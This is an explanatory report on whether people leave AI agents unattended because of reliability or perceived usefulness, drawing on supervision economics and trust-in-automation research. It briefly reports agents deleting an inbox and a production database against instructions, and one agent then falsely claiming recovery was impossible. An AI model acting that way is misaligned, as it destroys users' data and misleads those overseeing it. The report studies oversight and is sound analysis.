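# Does unattended use of AI agents follow their reliability or their perceived usefulness?

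## What is being asked, and how could the two answers be told apart?

An AI agent is an AI system that completes tasks by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works step by step, and many of its steps change something, such as a file, a database, or somebody's inbox. Agents can ask a person for permission before such steps, but people increasingly turn off these requests and leave the agent to run, sometimes overnight. This practice, called unattended autonomy, means letting an agent act without a person approving or watching its individual steps.

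In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the app developer Blahunka (2026) describes one such night. A session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, managed the work. For each new feature of a note-taking app, it started a fresh agent and approved that agent's plan. The agent built the feature and produced tests and a screen recording as proof. Two AI reviewers then checked the change, the agent fixed what they found, and the manager merged the result into the app's code and began the next feature. After 14.6 hours the app had eleven new features, and none of the steps Blahunka lists requires a human.

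People may leave agents running unattended overnight because the agents now make so few errors that watching them is a waste of time. Or the agents may still make plenty of errors, but people accept them to get eleven features by morning. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people first used agents at scale, and a good part of it comes from companies that sell agents and gain when customers use them more.

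### Prompts, reliability and usefulness

A permission prompt is an agent's request for a person's approval before it takes an action. In March 2026, Claude Code still required approval by default for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This makes it hard to leave the agent working overnight, since a prompt at one in the morning stops the work until somebody wakes and answers it.

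Auto-approval is a setting that lets an agent take some or all actions without a prompt. *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's manual page for Claude Code, lists a mode that lets the agent edit files unasked but still prompts for most other commands, and an "auto mode" in which a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. Bypass mode removes all or nearly all permission prompts. In Claude Code, for instance, an attempt to delete the user's home directory normally still triggers a prompt or a refusal. The command-line switch for bypass mode contains the word "dangerously". Anthropic tells users to use the mode only in isolated environments such as containers, where the agent cannot damage the host machine, and makes them accept responsibility in a dialog the first time.

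Reliability is how consistently an agent does what was asked without harmful side effects. Measuring it takes many runs, because one success proves little. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistency (does the same task come out the same way each time?), robustness (does performance survive a reworded instruction or a failed tool?), predictability (does the agent's stated confidence match its success?) and safety (how bad are the failures?). The paper treats all four separately from the average success rate. For outcome consistency, a task that the agent completes in a share *p* of repeated runs scores (2*p* − 1)², and the measure is the mean over all tasks. A task completed in half the runs scores 0, and one completed in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64. An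 agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds, so someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended needs to know both how often it succeeds and how much its results vary.

They also need to know how much damage an agent could do overnight. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% would still score well on average.

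Perceived usefulness is how much a user believes a tool improves their work, regardless of its measured effect. An agent can be very useful on most nights and do ruinous damage on one, so users can rate it highly even when its error record is poor. The journalist Goldman (2026) gives an example of each kind of night in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote of waking to find eight hours of work done, with files organised, three project plans drafted and travel booked. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, recounted how her agents ignored an instruction to ask first and deleted her entire inbox, after the same workflow had run properly for weeks on a test inbox.

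### Using, letting act, ceasing to watch

Three decisions are easy to confuse: whether to use an agent at all, whether to let it act without asking, and whether to stop watching it. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) bases its research on the distinction between wanting an AI's help and granting it authority. A developer may take suggestions from a tool all day and never let it run a command unapproved. So figures for how many people use agents are very weak evidence of how many leave them unattended.

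People can also let an agent act while still watching it. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and asked them to draw their own routines. The developers distinguished monitoring, in which they followed the agent's reasoning and commands as these appeared, from waiting, in which they left it running and turned to something else. While waiting, some planned the next job, and one participant mentioned YouTube. Some switched between monitoring and waiting within a single run. Reviewing the finished work was a separate stage.

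A permission setting records only the decision to let the agent act. One user may answer every prompt without reading any of them. Another may auto-approve everything but still read the output and stop the agent at the first odd command, so Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats interruptions, as well as approvals, as supervision.

A person who stops watching agents may still decide whether to accept their work. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight code repositories. The agents finish by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for someone to accept them, and Holloran reviews and merges them. The weakness of this arrangement is that the reviewer sees only the final output. Yuvanelis (2026), in *While the human's away, do the agents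 slip into foul play?*, describes an overnight job whose launcher could not find the agent program, so no agent started. The morning report still contained, twelve times, a request for someone to push finished work by hand. The same sentence had appeared two nights earlier, after real runs, and Yuvanelis had not caught the problem.

### A scale of autonomy

Choudhuri and colleagues took a five-level scale from the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris, ordered its levels by who decides and who acts, and used it to survey developers at Microsoft.

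| Level | The person | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Decides and acts | Has no role |
| 2. Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests |
| 3. Consensual | Must sign off before the result takes effect | Acts |
| 4. Monitored | May veto | Decides and acts |
| 5. Full automation | Has minimal involvement | Decides and acts |

At level 3, the AI's work has no effect until a person approves it. At level 4, it takes effect unless a person objects, so someone who is asleep or distracted has in practice consented.

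An arrangement's level depends on whether one counts single steps or finished work as the action. Holloran's agents work between reviews without step-by-step approval, which looks like level 4 or 5, but no change enters the code until Holloran merges it, which is level 3. In Blahunka's loop an AI also does the merging, so both the commands and the finished features are at the higher levels. A statistic on "autonomy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it counts.

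The level numbers on other scales do not correspond to these. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. At level 4 the user is an "approver", whom the agent involves only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that requires approval. At level 5 the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper lists how to prevent users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals as an open design question for level 4. The Endsley and Kiris scale records who has the authority to decide, but not whether that person is paying attention.

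### Three explanations

The argument that unattended use follows reliability starts from the length of the tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, observed that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over twenty of them. If the steps fail independently and the agent repairs nothing, the chance that all twenty go right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 99% accuracy on each step, the chance is 82%. A small gain in per-step accuracy can therefore make a long unattended run a reasonable risk when it wasn't before. On this view, people stop checking because they no longer find errors when they check.

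On the usefulness view, errors may be as common as ever, but the successes outweigh them, and approving every step would cancel the gain. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. An experiment that finds no improvement is not an error by the agent, but the tradeoff is similar when errors are easy to discard, because the person can keep the useful results and ignore the rest.

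Both accounts assume that users decide to leave an agent unattended, but people may just use whatever setting the product or their employer gives them, such as the default described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An increase in unattended use would then reflect a vendor's or manager's choice, and the reasons for that choice might be reliability, usefulness or something else.

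Reliability and usefulness are hard to separate because a more reliable agent is nearly always more useful. An agent that completes nine tasks in ten instead of six makes fewer errors and gets more done, so if people then leave it unattended more often, either could be the reason. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where one quantity changes and the other doesn't. An agent that becomes faster or cheaper at the same error rate is more useful but no more reliable. Cases where only reliability improves are much harder to find, since almost any drop in errors saves someone some cleanup. This gives the usefulness explanation a slightly unfair advantage, because some evidence can support it alone, while most evidence for the reliability explanation supports both.

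### Five tests

One test is how autonomy changes over time. Anthropic reasons that if autonomy depended on model capability alone, it should jump with each new model. If it follows reliability, it should also jump with new models, but the jumps should be large where measured error rates fell a lot and small where they did not. Steady growth as users gain experience and bring more ambitious work fits the usefulness explanation better. A sudden change on the day a vendor changes a setting would suggest that default settings are responsible.

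None of these patterns is decisive. A new model can be both more useful and more reliable, so a jump fits both answers. Smooth growth might mean that users are slowly discovering how reliable the models already were. That reading is consistent with what Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang", the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. Anthropic's measure of autonomy, the time an agent works before it stops, is also imperfect, because a better model may finish the same job sooner and so appear less autonomous.

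Comparing models at a single moment avoids the problem of time. Suppose one model completes more tasks, while another completes fewer but less often fails in surprising or destructive ways. If unattended use follows reliability, people should leave the second model unattended more often. If it follows perceived usefulness, they should do so with the first. If it follows defaults, it should depend on the product and not on the model inside it. Such pairs can exist, since Rabanser and colleagues argue that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. But users choose their models, and cautious people may pick the more reliable one and then watch it closely out of habit, which would hide the effect of reliability.

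Comparing tasks gives a sharper contrast, because the same person uses the same agent for many of them. The most telling tasks are those that an agent often gets wrong but where errors do little harm. Yoav Shoham, a former principal scientist at Google, gave Goldman the example of having an agent read 10,000 websites overnight and bring back tidbits of information. If people leave agents alone with such work despite frequent errors, usefulness is the better explanation. Tasks with rare but terrible errors separate the two answers less well, since a sensible person would keep watching whether they were guided by reliability or by usefulness. If people follow a uniform default, unattended use should differ little between tasks. People may also hold on to a task for reasons unrelated to errors or output, so Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers how far they identified with each task and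 how accountable they felt for it.

The two answers predict different behavior after a failure. If someone in Yue's position had left the agent alone because it was reliable, then a week after the inbox disappeared she would no longer have that reason, and she should bring back the prompts, shorten the runs or stop. If she had left it alone because it was useful, she should restore what she can, perhaps confine the agent to a place where it can do less damage, and carry on. A person who never chose the setting will probably leave it as it is. But the test works only for failures that people notice. Between the first false report and the night that exposed it, Yuvanelis didn't know about the error but behaved exactly like someone who had seen and accepted it.

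The last comparison is between stated trust and actual use. If people leave agents unattended because they find them reliable, those who report the most trust should also approve the fewest actions by hand. Widespread unattended use among people who say they distrust the output would be evidence against this explanation and for either perceived usefulness or default settings. Telling those two apart would require knowing whether the distrustful users had turned off the approval prompts themselves. Even then, unattended use can be consistent with distrust, because a developer may let an agent run all night and read every line of its output in the morning. A usage record that shows only the missing prompts would not distinguish this developer from one who merges everything unread.

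## When does it pay to leave an agent unattended?

A developer who has handed a task to an agent can watch it work or do something else. Watching takes time, but the developer may catch a failure before it does its full damage. Whether watching is worth the time depends on how often the agent fails, how much damage a failure does and how good the developer is at spotting one. The simple model below, which was built for this question and not taken from the literature, combines these factors.

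### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the chance that the agent succeeds and *V* the value of a success. A failure that nobody catches costs *L*. A failure that the person catches has a net cost of *r*, mostly for cleaning up. The detection rate *d* is the share of failures that the person's checking catches, and *s* is the cost of supervising one task. A supervised task is then worth, on average,

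*pV* − (1 − *p*)(*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*) − *s*

and an unattended one

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *r*) − *s*, so leaving the agent alone pays when

*s* > (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *r*).

The right-hand side is the expected loss that supervision prevents, which is the chance of a failure, times the chance of catching it, times how much catching it reduces the loss.

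*V* has dropped out because a success is worth the same whether or not anybody watched. *V* still matters for whether to use the agent at all, since unattended use beats doing nothing only if *pV* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*. But if the other quantities are equal, a task worth $10,000 warrants as much watching as a task worth $300. In its simplest form, then, the model gives people no reason to stop watching because successes are worth so much, which is what the usefulness explanation says they do.

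Factory inspection has had a similar rule for decades. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes a criterion that the quality-control writer W. E. Deming proposed in 1986. Under it, a factory should inspect every piece if the fraction of defectives is above the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspect none if the fraction is below that ratio. Under the break-even rule, rearranged in the same way, a person should watch the agent when its failure rate exceeds *s* / *d*(*L* − *r*). This equals Deming's ratio if inspection never misses a defect and a caught defect costs nothing. People who check agents miss many failures, which changes the answer more than one might expect.

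### A worked example

Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of its tasks, an uncaught failure costs $500 and a caught one $100, and a human supervisor catches 90% of failures. Supervision then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $400, or $18, per task. A supervisor whose time costs $90 an hour should therefore spend at most 12 minutes on each task.

A detection rate of 90% is optimistic. Paid testers in an experiment by Anthropic caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate supervising the same agent is worth $2.72.

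| Agent succeeds | Person catches | Supervision is worth | Time at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | $18.00 | 12 min |
| 98% | 90% | $7.20 | 4 min 48 s |
| 95% | 13.6% | $2.72 | 1 min 49 s |
| 80% | 13.6% | $10.88 | 7 min 15 s |

Cutting the agent's failure rate from 5% to 2% reduces the value of watching it by more than half, but replacing the careful checker with the poor one reduces that value far more, even though the agent stays the same.

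Suppose that supervising a task takes ten minutes, or $15. The careful checker should watch even the agent that succeeds 95% of the time. The poor checker should leave even the agent that fails one task in five unattended, because ten minutes of poor checking cost more than they save. Poor checking can therefore justify leaving an unreliable agent unattended, but it can't justify using that agent at all. The expected loss is $100 a task, so a success has to be worth more than $125 to cover it. Better checking could still be worthwhile, since a checker who caught 90% of this agent's failures could profitably spend 48 minutes on each task.

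It is hard to say how large *s* is in practice. Of the developer activities that Park and colleagues observed, monitoring and reviewing belong in *s*, while manual fixes and corrective instructions belong mostly in *r*. Planning takes place either way. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study in which verification took 22.4% of session time. If an hour's session yields one task, that is about 13 minutes, or $20, slightly more than even the careful checker should spend. If it yields three tasks, the cost per task is well below the careful checker's limit but still well above the poor checker's.

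The checker could also be a machine. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives an expected-value criterion for choosing between a human and a machine, based on the misses and false alarms of each, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of failure. The break-even rule has no separate term for false alarms, so *s* has to include the cost of stopping a run that was going well. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. A checker that good would save $17.80 a task on the 95% agent without taking up anyone's time. But Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, and the figure covers only dangerous commands, while an agent can build the wrong feature without running any.

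### How the value of success comes back

So far *s* has been a wage multiplied by some minutes, but a person watching one agent can't use those minutes to start another. If a success is worth $200 and a failure loses $500, an unattended task given to the 95% agent yields $190 − $25, or $165 on average. If the ten minutes spent watching one task would have been enough to set up another, watching costs $165 rather than $15, which is far more than anyone in the table above saves. The model therefore supports one form of the usefulness explanation, that people stop watching because their attention can earn more elsewhere.

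Leaving an agent unattended is useful only for people who have a queue of worthwhile tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many agents people ran at once in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during one week in June 2026. Around two-thirds of outside users (63.9% of those on personal plans and 67.4% of those on business plans) never ran two at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, and the company gains if others adopt their way of working. Most outside users apparently didn't run a second agent instead of watching the first, though they may well have done other work or taken a break.

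Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This is consistent with fewer interruptions freeing people for other work. But those users may have been more productive to begin with, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure value.

When several agents are running, how much is lost by attending to one depends on what the others need. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that each lack a piece of information and can search for it or ask a person, who answers at most one question at a time. Each unfinished task adds a delay cost in every period. They define the "pairwise price of shared attention" as the cost of two tasks that share the person minus the sum of their costs when each has the person to itself. They prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal.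 On 864 synthetic cases, a policy based on the pairwise prices reduced costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it does not address poor checking.

*V* can also affect *r*. In the example, the $100 pays for cleaning up after a caught failure, and the person then abandons the task. If the person could finish the job for the same $100, each caught failure would also bring in the $200, *r* would become −$100, and careful supervision would be worth $27 a task instead of $18. In that case, a higher *V* is a reason to supervise more. This effect is much weaker than the opposite one, because the person gains the $200 only in the 4.5% of runs where the agent fails and the person notices, whereas watching takes attention in every run. For somebody with other agents to start, a high *V* is therefore, on balance,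 a reason to supervise less.

### How published models compare

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents the closest published model, in which a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and choose how hard to check. A worker who detects an error tries to rescue the task by redoing it, at a cost *c* and with a chance *q* of getting it right. In the notation above, detecting an error is worth *q*(*V* + *L*) − *c*. If the redo always succeeds, this is the same as the $600 used to calculate the $27 figure.

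Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice switches abruptly between the three options, so two workers of nearly equal skill may sensibly behave quite differently. They also find that a better AI can make the results worse for the employer, because it leads people who are bad at checking to stop doing the work by hand. To show how the model could be used with data, they fitted it to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 patient cases. The clinician alone got 44.7% entirely right, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI 39.5%. The fit implies that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors, while checking took about 62% as long as diagnosing unaided. Data from one clinician can't test the model, and the detection rate depends on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that the 13.6% in the example is not absurdly low.

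*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the cost of oversight for each decision. A decision the agent makes alone has a low unit cost, plus a penalty if it is wrong, while a decision passed to a person has a higher unit cost. To minimise the total, the agent should pass a decision to a person whenever the penalty times the chance of error exceeds the person's extra cost. This formula also omits *V*. It applies the penalty only to errors the agent makes alone, so a person who approves a bad action adds no penalty. This in effect sets *d* to 1, so the formula will recommend more human approval than real approvers can justify.

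### What the averages hide

A single figure for *L* doesn't show how the losses are spread. Suppose that 99 in 100 uncaught failures cost $100 and the other costs $40,100. The average is still $500, and careful supervision is still worth $18 a task, but all of that value comes from catching the expensive failure. With a 5% failure rate, the expensive failure occurs on average once in 2,000 runs, so a person who has run 200 tasks has about a 90% chance of never having seen it. In that person's experience, an uncaught failure costs $100, the same as a caught one, and supervision is worth nothing. Even someone who is careful and good at arithmetic could reach this conclusion, without any of the psychological biases that also lead people to misjudge rare failures.

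Systems with similar average accuracy can also need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second system's failures were easier to identify.

The rule also treats *p* as fixed, but an agent's errors tend to come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe a coding agent that first tried to read a script from the wrong location and later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already read the code containing that step. In two archives of agent runs, models that took earlier errors into account predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. The analysis is exploratory,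 and the error labels in one archive are provisional. If the pattern holds, it makes sense to leave the agent alone until something goes wrong and then watch it closely for a while. Yan and colleagues work out such a policy on the assumption that the supervisor sees errors promptly. A supervisor who is asleep would miss the first error and its warning that more may follow.

Deming's criterion has the same weakness. Papadakis, who worked in manufacturing quality control, points out that it assumes the process is continuously monitored and no batches were made while it was out of control. In several of the factories he examined, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. An agent that gets a new model every few months and a new kind of task every few days hardly meets Deming's assumption.

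The answer also depends on whose losses *L* includes. If an uncaught failure costs the user $500 and other people $1,500, the user should still spend no more than 12 minutes on careful supervision, but the limit rises to 57 minutes if everyone's losses count. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this gap to grow. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and cannot fall in the same way. More work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and deploying it unchecked is "privately rational" because others bear part of the harm. Automated checking would weaken this argument, but they reply that an AI that checks another AI may share its blind spots. Huang and colleagues find a similar gap inside a firm, where an employee who loses less from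 a failure than the employer does will check less than the employer would like.

Finally, nobody knows these quantities. Baudin thinks Deming's formula is logically beyond dispute but concedes that "we don't really know where the Tipping Point is", since most of the cost of a defect is damage to a reputation. People also don't know their own detection rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 participants who oversaw agents' work and found that the share of defects they caught varied substantially from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same. A person who believes that *d* is 0.9 when it is 0.136 will supervise more than the results justify or, more dangerously, will use an agent that is worth using only under good supervision.

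### Making failures cheaper instead of rarer

*L*, the cost of an uncaught failure, is the easiest term in the rule for a user to change without waiting for a better model. Version control keeps earlier states of a codebase, backups do the same for other data, and a sandbox confines the agent to where it can do little harm. The agent still makes as many mistakes, but they do less damage. If a good backup cuts the cost of an uncaught failure from $500 to $150, careful supervision of the 95% agent is worth $2.25 a task, or a minute and a half of the user's time. If the cost stayed at $500, the failure rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% to get the same result.

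Developers do reason like this. Five of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted agents' plans that they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. One of them said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. At $90 an hour that is $45, so a reversible mistake still costs money, though less than an irreversible one. Unattended use can therefore grow simply because errors have become easier to undo, even if error rates and the value of successes stay the same.

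Undoing an agent's actions can be difficult. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state, the power to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools above R0, they placed 115 in R4. These are draft labels made with AI assistance, and when one author reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched. Most of the mismatches were in the direction of harder to undo.

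Their experiments show how an ordinary undo can go wrong. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased edits someone else had made since. Deleting a table the agent had added to a database could also delete a row entered later, and leave the database looking just as it had at the start. A standard way of reversing a commit in Git, the most common version control system, failed to restore a merge that had been in progress. The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the more later work stands in the way of reversing it, so leaving an agent alone all night can make recovery harder, even though the backup was meant to make it easier.

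Agent software can often undo only part of what an agent has done. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes common frameworks whose rollback restores files but not the programs that were running, so the two no longer match. Of 435 works on agents surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), 27 offer any form of rollback, and very few can reverse an effect on the outside world such as a payment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible for irreversible actions, but also grants that human oversight can be burdensome enough to defeat the purpose of having an agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes are safe but need a good deal of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

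Users can misjudge reversibility in either direction. Yan and colleagues describe how, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database against repeated instructions and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Reversibility is also separate from severity. A refund reverses a mistaken charge, but the customer may have missed the rent in the meantime, while a trivial message to a stranger can't be undone but does no damage. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify reversibility separately from severity.

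A person can also let the agent run and step in only before actions that are hard to undo. In the example with the $40,100 failure, approving only the steps that could cause it would save the same $18 as watching everything, in a fraction of the time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs, all from one older model, and found that such a gate would have stopped for approval at 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or just over a fifth. A cruder rule that only separates reading from writing would have stopped at 1,895. Their finer classes therefore did not reduce interruptions, but with an added check on data leaving the session, they caught more of the attacks in a separate set of runs. Anthropic makes auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

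## What does research on technology adoption and trust in automation predict?

Hardly anyone knows the quantities in the break-even rule, so people decide based on whether the agent seems to help, whether they trust it and what has happened so far. Researchers were studying these impressions, and the choices people base on them, decades before AI agents existed.

### Usefulness, ease and use

In the 1980s, many companies bought software that their employees rarely used. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) tried to predict which programs people would accept. He wrote two six-item questionnaires, one for perceived usefulness and one for perceived ease of use, meaning how strongly a person believes that a system would take no effort to use. In one study, 112 people at IBM reported how much they already used an email system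 and a text editor. In another, 40 MBA students tried two graphics programs and predicted how much they would use them.

Perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with reported use at IBM and 0.85 with the students' predictions, while ease of use had correlations of 0.45 and 0.59. Squaring these gives the share of the variation that each belief accounts for, which is 40% and 72% for usefulness and 20% and 35% for ease of use. Ease of use also seemed to affect use mostly by making a program seem more useful, since a program that takes less effort helps more. These results became the technology acceptance model, in which beliefs about a system shape the intention to use it, and the intention shapes use. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), by Davis and two co-authors, followed MBA students for 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variance in the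 students' intentions, and what other people thought they should do explained none.

*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris, Davis and colleagues, 2003) reintroduced other people's opinions as a factor in adoption. It compared eight existing models on employees whose organisations were introducing new software. Individually, the models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intentions to use the software, while a unified model that merged them explained about 70%. The unified model has four main factors. Performance expectancy is another name for perceived usefulness, and effort expectancy is another name for ease of use. Social influence mattered mainly where use was compulsory. Facilitating conditions, such as technical support, affect use directly rather than through intention.

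Researchers studying online shopping added trust and risk to models of technology adoption, because a shopper can find a website very useful and still fear losing money. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, found that trust in the seller and perceived usefulness both predicted experienced shoppers' intentions, and that trust also raised perceived usefulness. Pavlou (2003), in *Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce*, added perceived risk, which trust reduces.

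Reliability could still be the underlying cause of perceived usefulness, because the acceptance studies did not measure error rates that could separate the two.

They also had trouble measuring use. Davis's participants reported both their opinion of a program and how much they used it, so a general liking for the program could raise both figures. Szajna tested the model against recorded email use in *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) and argued for recorded over self-reported figures. Lucas and Spitler (1996), in *Extending the Technology Acceptance Model*, were less sure that recordings help. They studied brokers and sales assistants at an investment bank, and pointed out that a broker may leave a stock ticker on the screen all day, and monitoring software can't detect whether the broker looks at it. Logs of agent runs likewise don't show whether anyone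 is watching. Lucas and Spitler also found signs that weaker brokers used their workstations more than stronger ones, so heavy use is poor evidence of benefit.

A more serious objection is that acceptance models explain whether people use a technology, but not whether they supervise it. A spreadsheet of the 1980s did little until somebody pressed a key, so nobody had to decide whether to watch it work. With an agent, people have to decide both whether to use it and whether to watch it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single code fix. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, the main concern is whether it is correct and suits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same fix unreviewed, the main concern becomes the damage a failure could do, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the software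 breaks. The paper presents a conceptual framework without data, but it shows why a high score for "this agent is useful" can't be taken to mean that people are willing to leave it unsupervised. To apply an acceptance model to unattended use, researchers would have to ask people how useful they find it to leave the agent unwatched.

### Profit and the spread of hybrid corn

Economists have mostly skipped the questionnaires and asked what adopters stood to gain. Their standard case is hybrid corn, a seed produced by crossing inbred lines, which American farmers began planting on a large scale in the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to its share of the corn acreage in each area:

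*P*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *b* is the speed and *a* sets the starting date. With *b* = 1, an area takes about four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and with *b* = 0.5 it takes about eight. Griliches could then ask why the three numbers differed from place to place.

The starting dates depended largely on the sellers. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Griliches (1960) explains in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the largest profits, so the delay in the South was not simply due to slow farmers.

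Farmers switched to hybrid corn faster where they gained more from it, which depended on the extra bushels per acre and the acres of corn per farm. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, but a 15% increase adds 7.5 bushels to an acre that yields 50 and only 3 to an acre that yields 20. The share of corn that eventually became hybrid also depended on the gains. Nearly all the corn in the Corn Belt became hybrid, but in the dry west of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota the share levelled off at 30 to 60%, because the seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

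The hybrid corn case comes close to separating usefulness from reliability, because the seed's percentage advantage stayed about the same while its value to the farmer varied. Applied to agents, it suggests that among people using the same agent with the same error rate, those with the most work waiting should be the first to leave it running unattended. The farmers also limited their risk, since almost none planted all their corn acreage with hybrids the first time.

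Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes the account of the early years. In field trials across Iowa between 1926 and 1940, hybrids beat ordinary varieties by at least 1% in all but two of 166 comparisons. But higher yields didn't guarantee higher profits, because farmers had to buy new hybrid seed each year instead of saving their own, and Sutch finds no clear economic advantage as late as 1936. He attributes the early uptake to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. He argues that later adopters responded to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, in which one experimental hybrid held up strikingly well.

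Sutch's case is strongest for Iowa before 1937 and does much less to explain why Alabama later adopted more slowly than Iowa. But it makes it harder to infer motives from an adoption curve, because a seller's promotion produced the same early rise that profit to farmers would have. Surviving a drought is also closer to reliability than to usefulness in an average year, so some farmers may have switched because of how the seed performed in bad years.

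### Trust, self-confidence and manual control

Unlike the office and corn studies, Lee and Moray's 1992 study involved people supervising a machine. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults and tracked how participants' trust and choice of control changed. Trust fell after a fault and recovered over several trials.

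Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with such a plant and also asked participants how confident they were in their own manual control. People tended to choose automatic control when they trusted the controller more than themselves. Trust, self-confidence and each person's general preference for manual or automatic control together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three controllers. That is a very good fit, but the general preferences account for part of it.

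The last of Lee's experiments showed that people monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray found the same inverse relationship in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Unlike the acceptance studies, both studies measured supervision itself.

Yet trust in a machine can differ from its reliability. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, notes that participants in the pasteurisation experiments turned to an unreliable controller when faults made the plant too hard to run by hand, since a poor controller was still better than none. Similarly, a developer who barely knows a programming language might let an agent work in it unattended at an error rate that an expert would not accept.

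*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) combines this research into an account that most later work builds on. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine where they shouldn't, and distrust leads them to reject one that would have helped them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, overtrusted a faulty navigation system, which took them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground.

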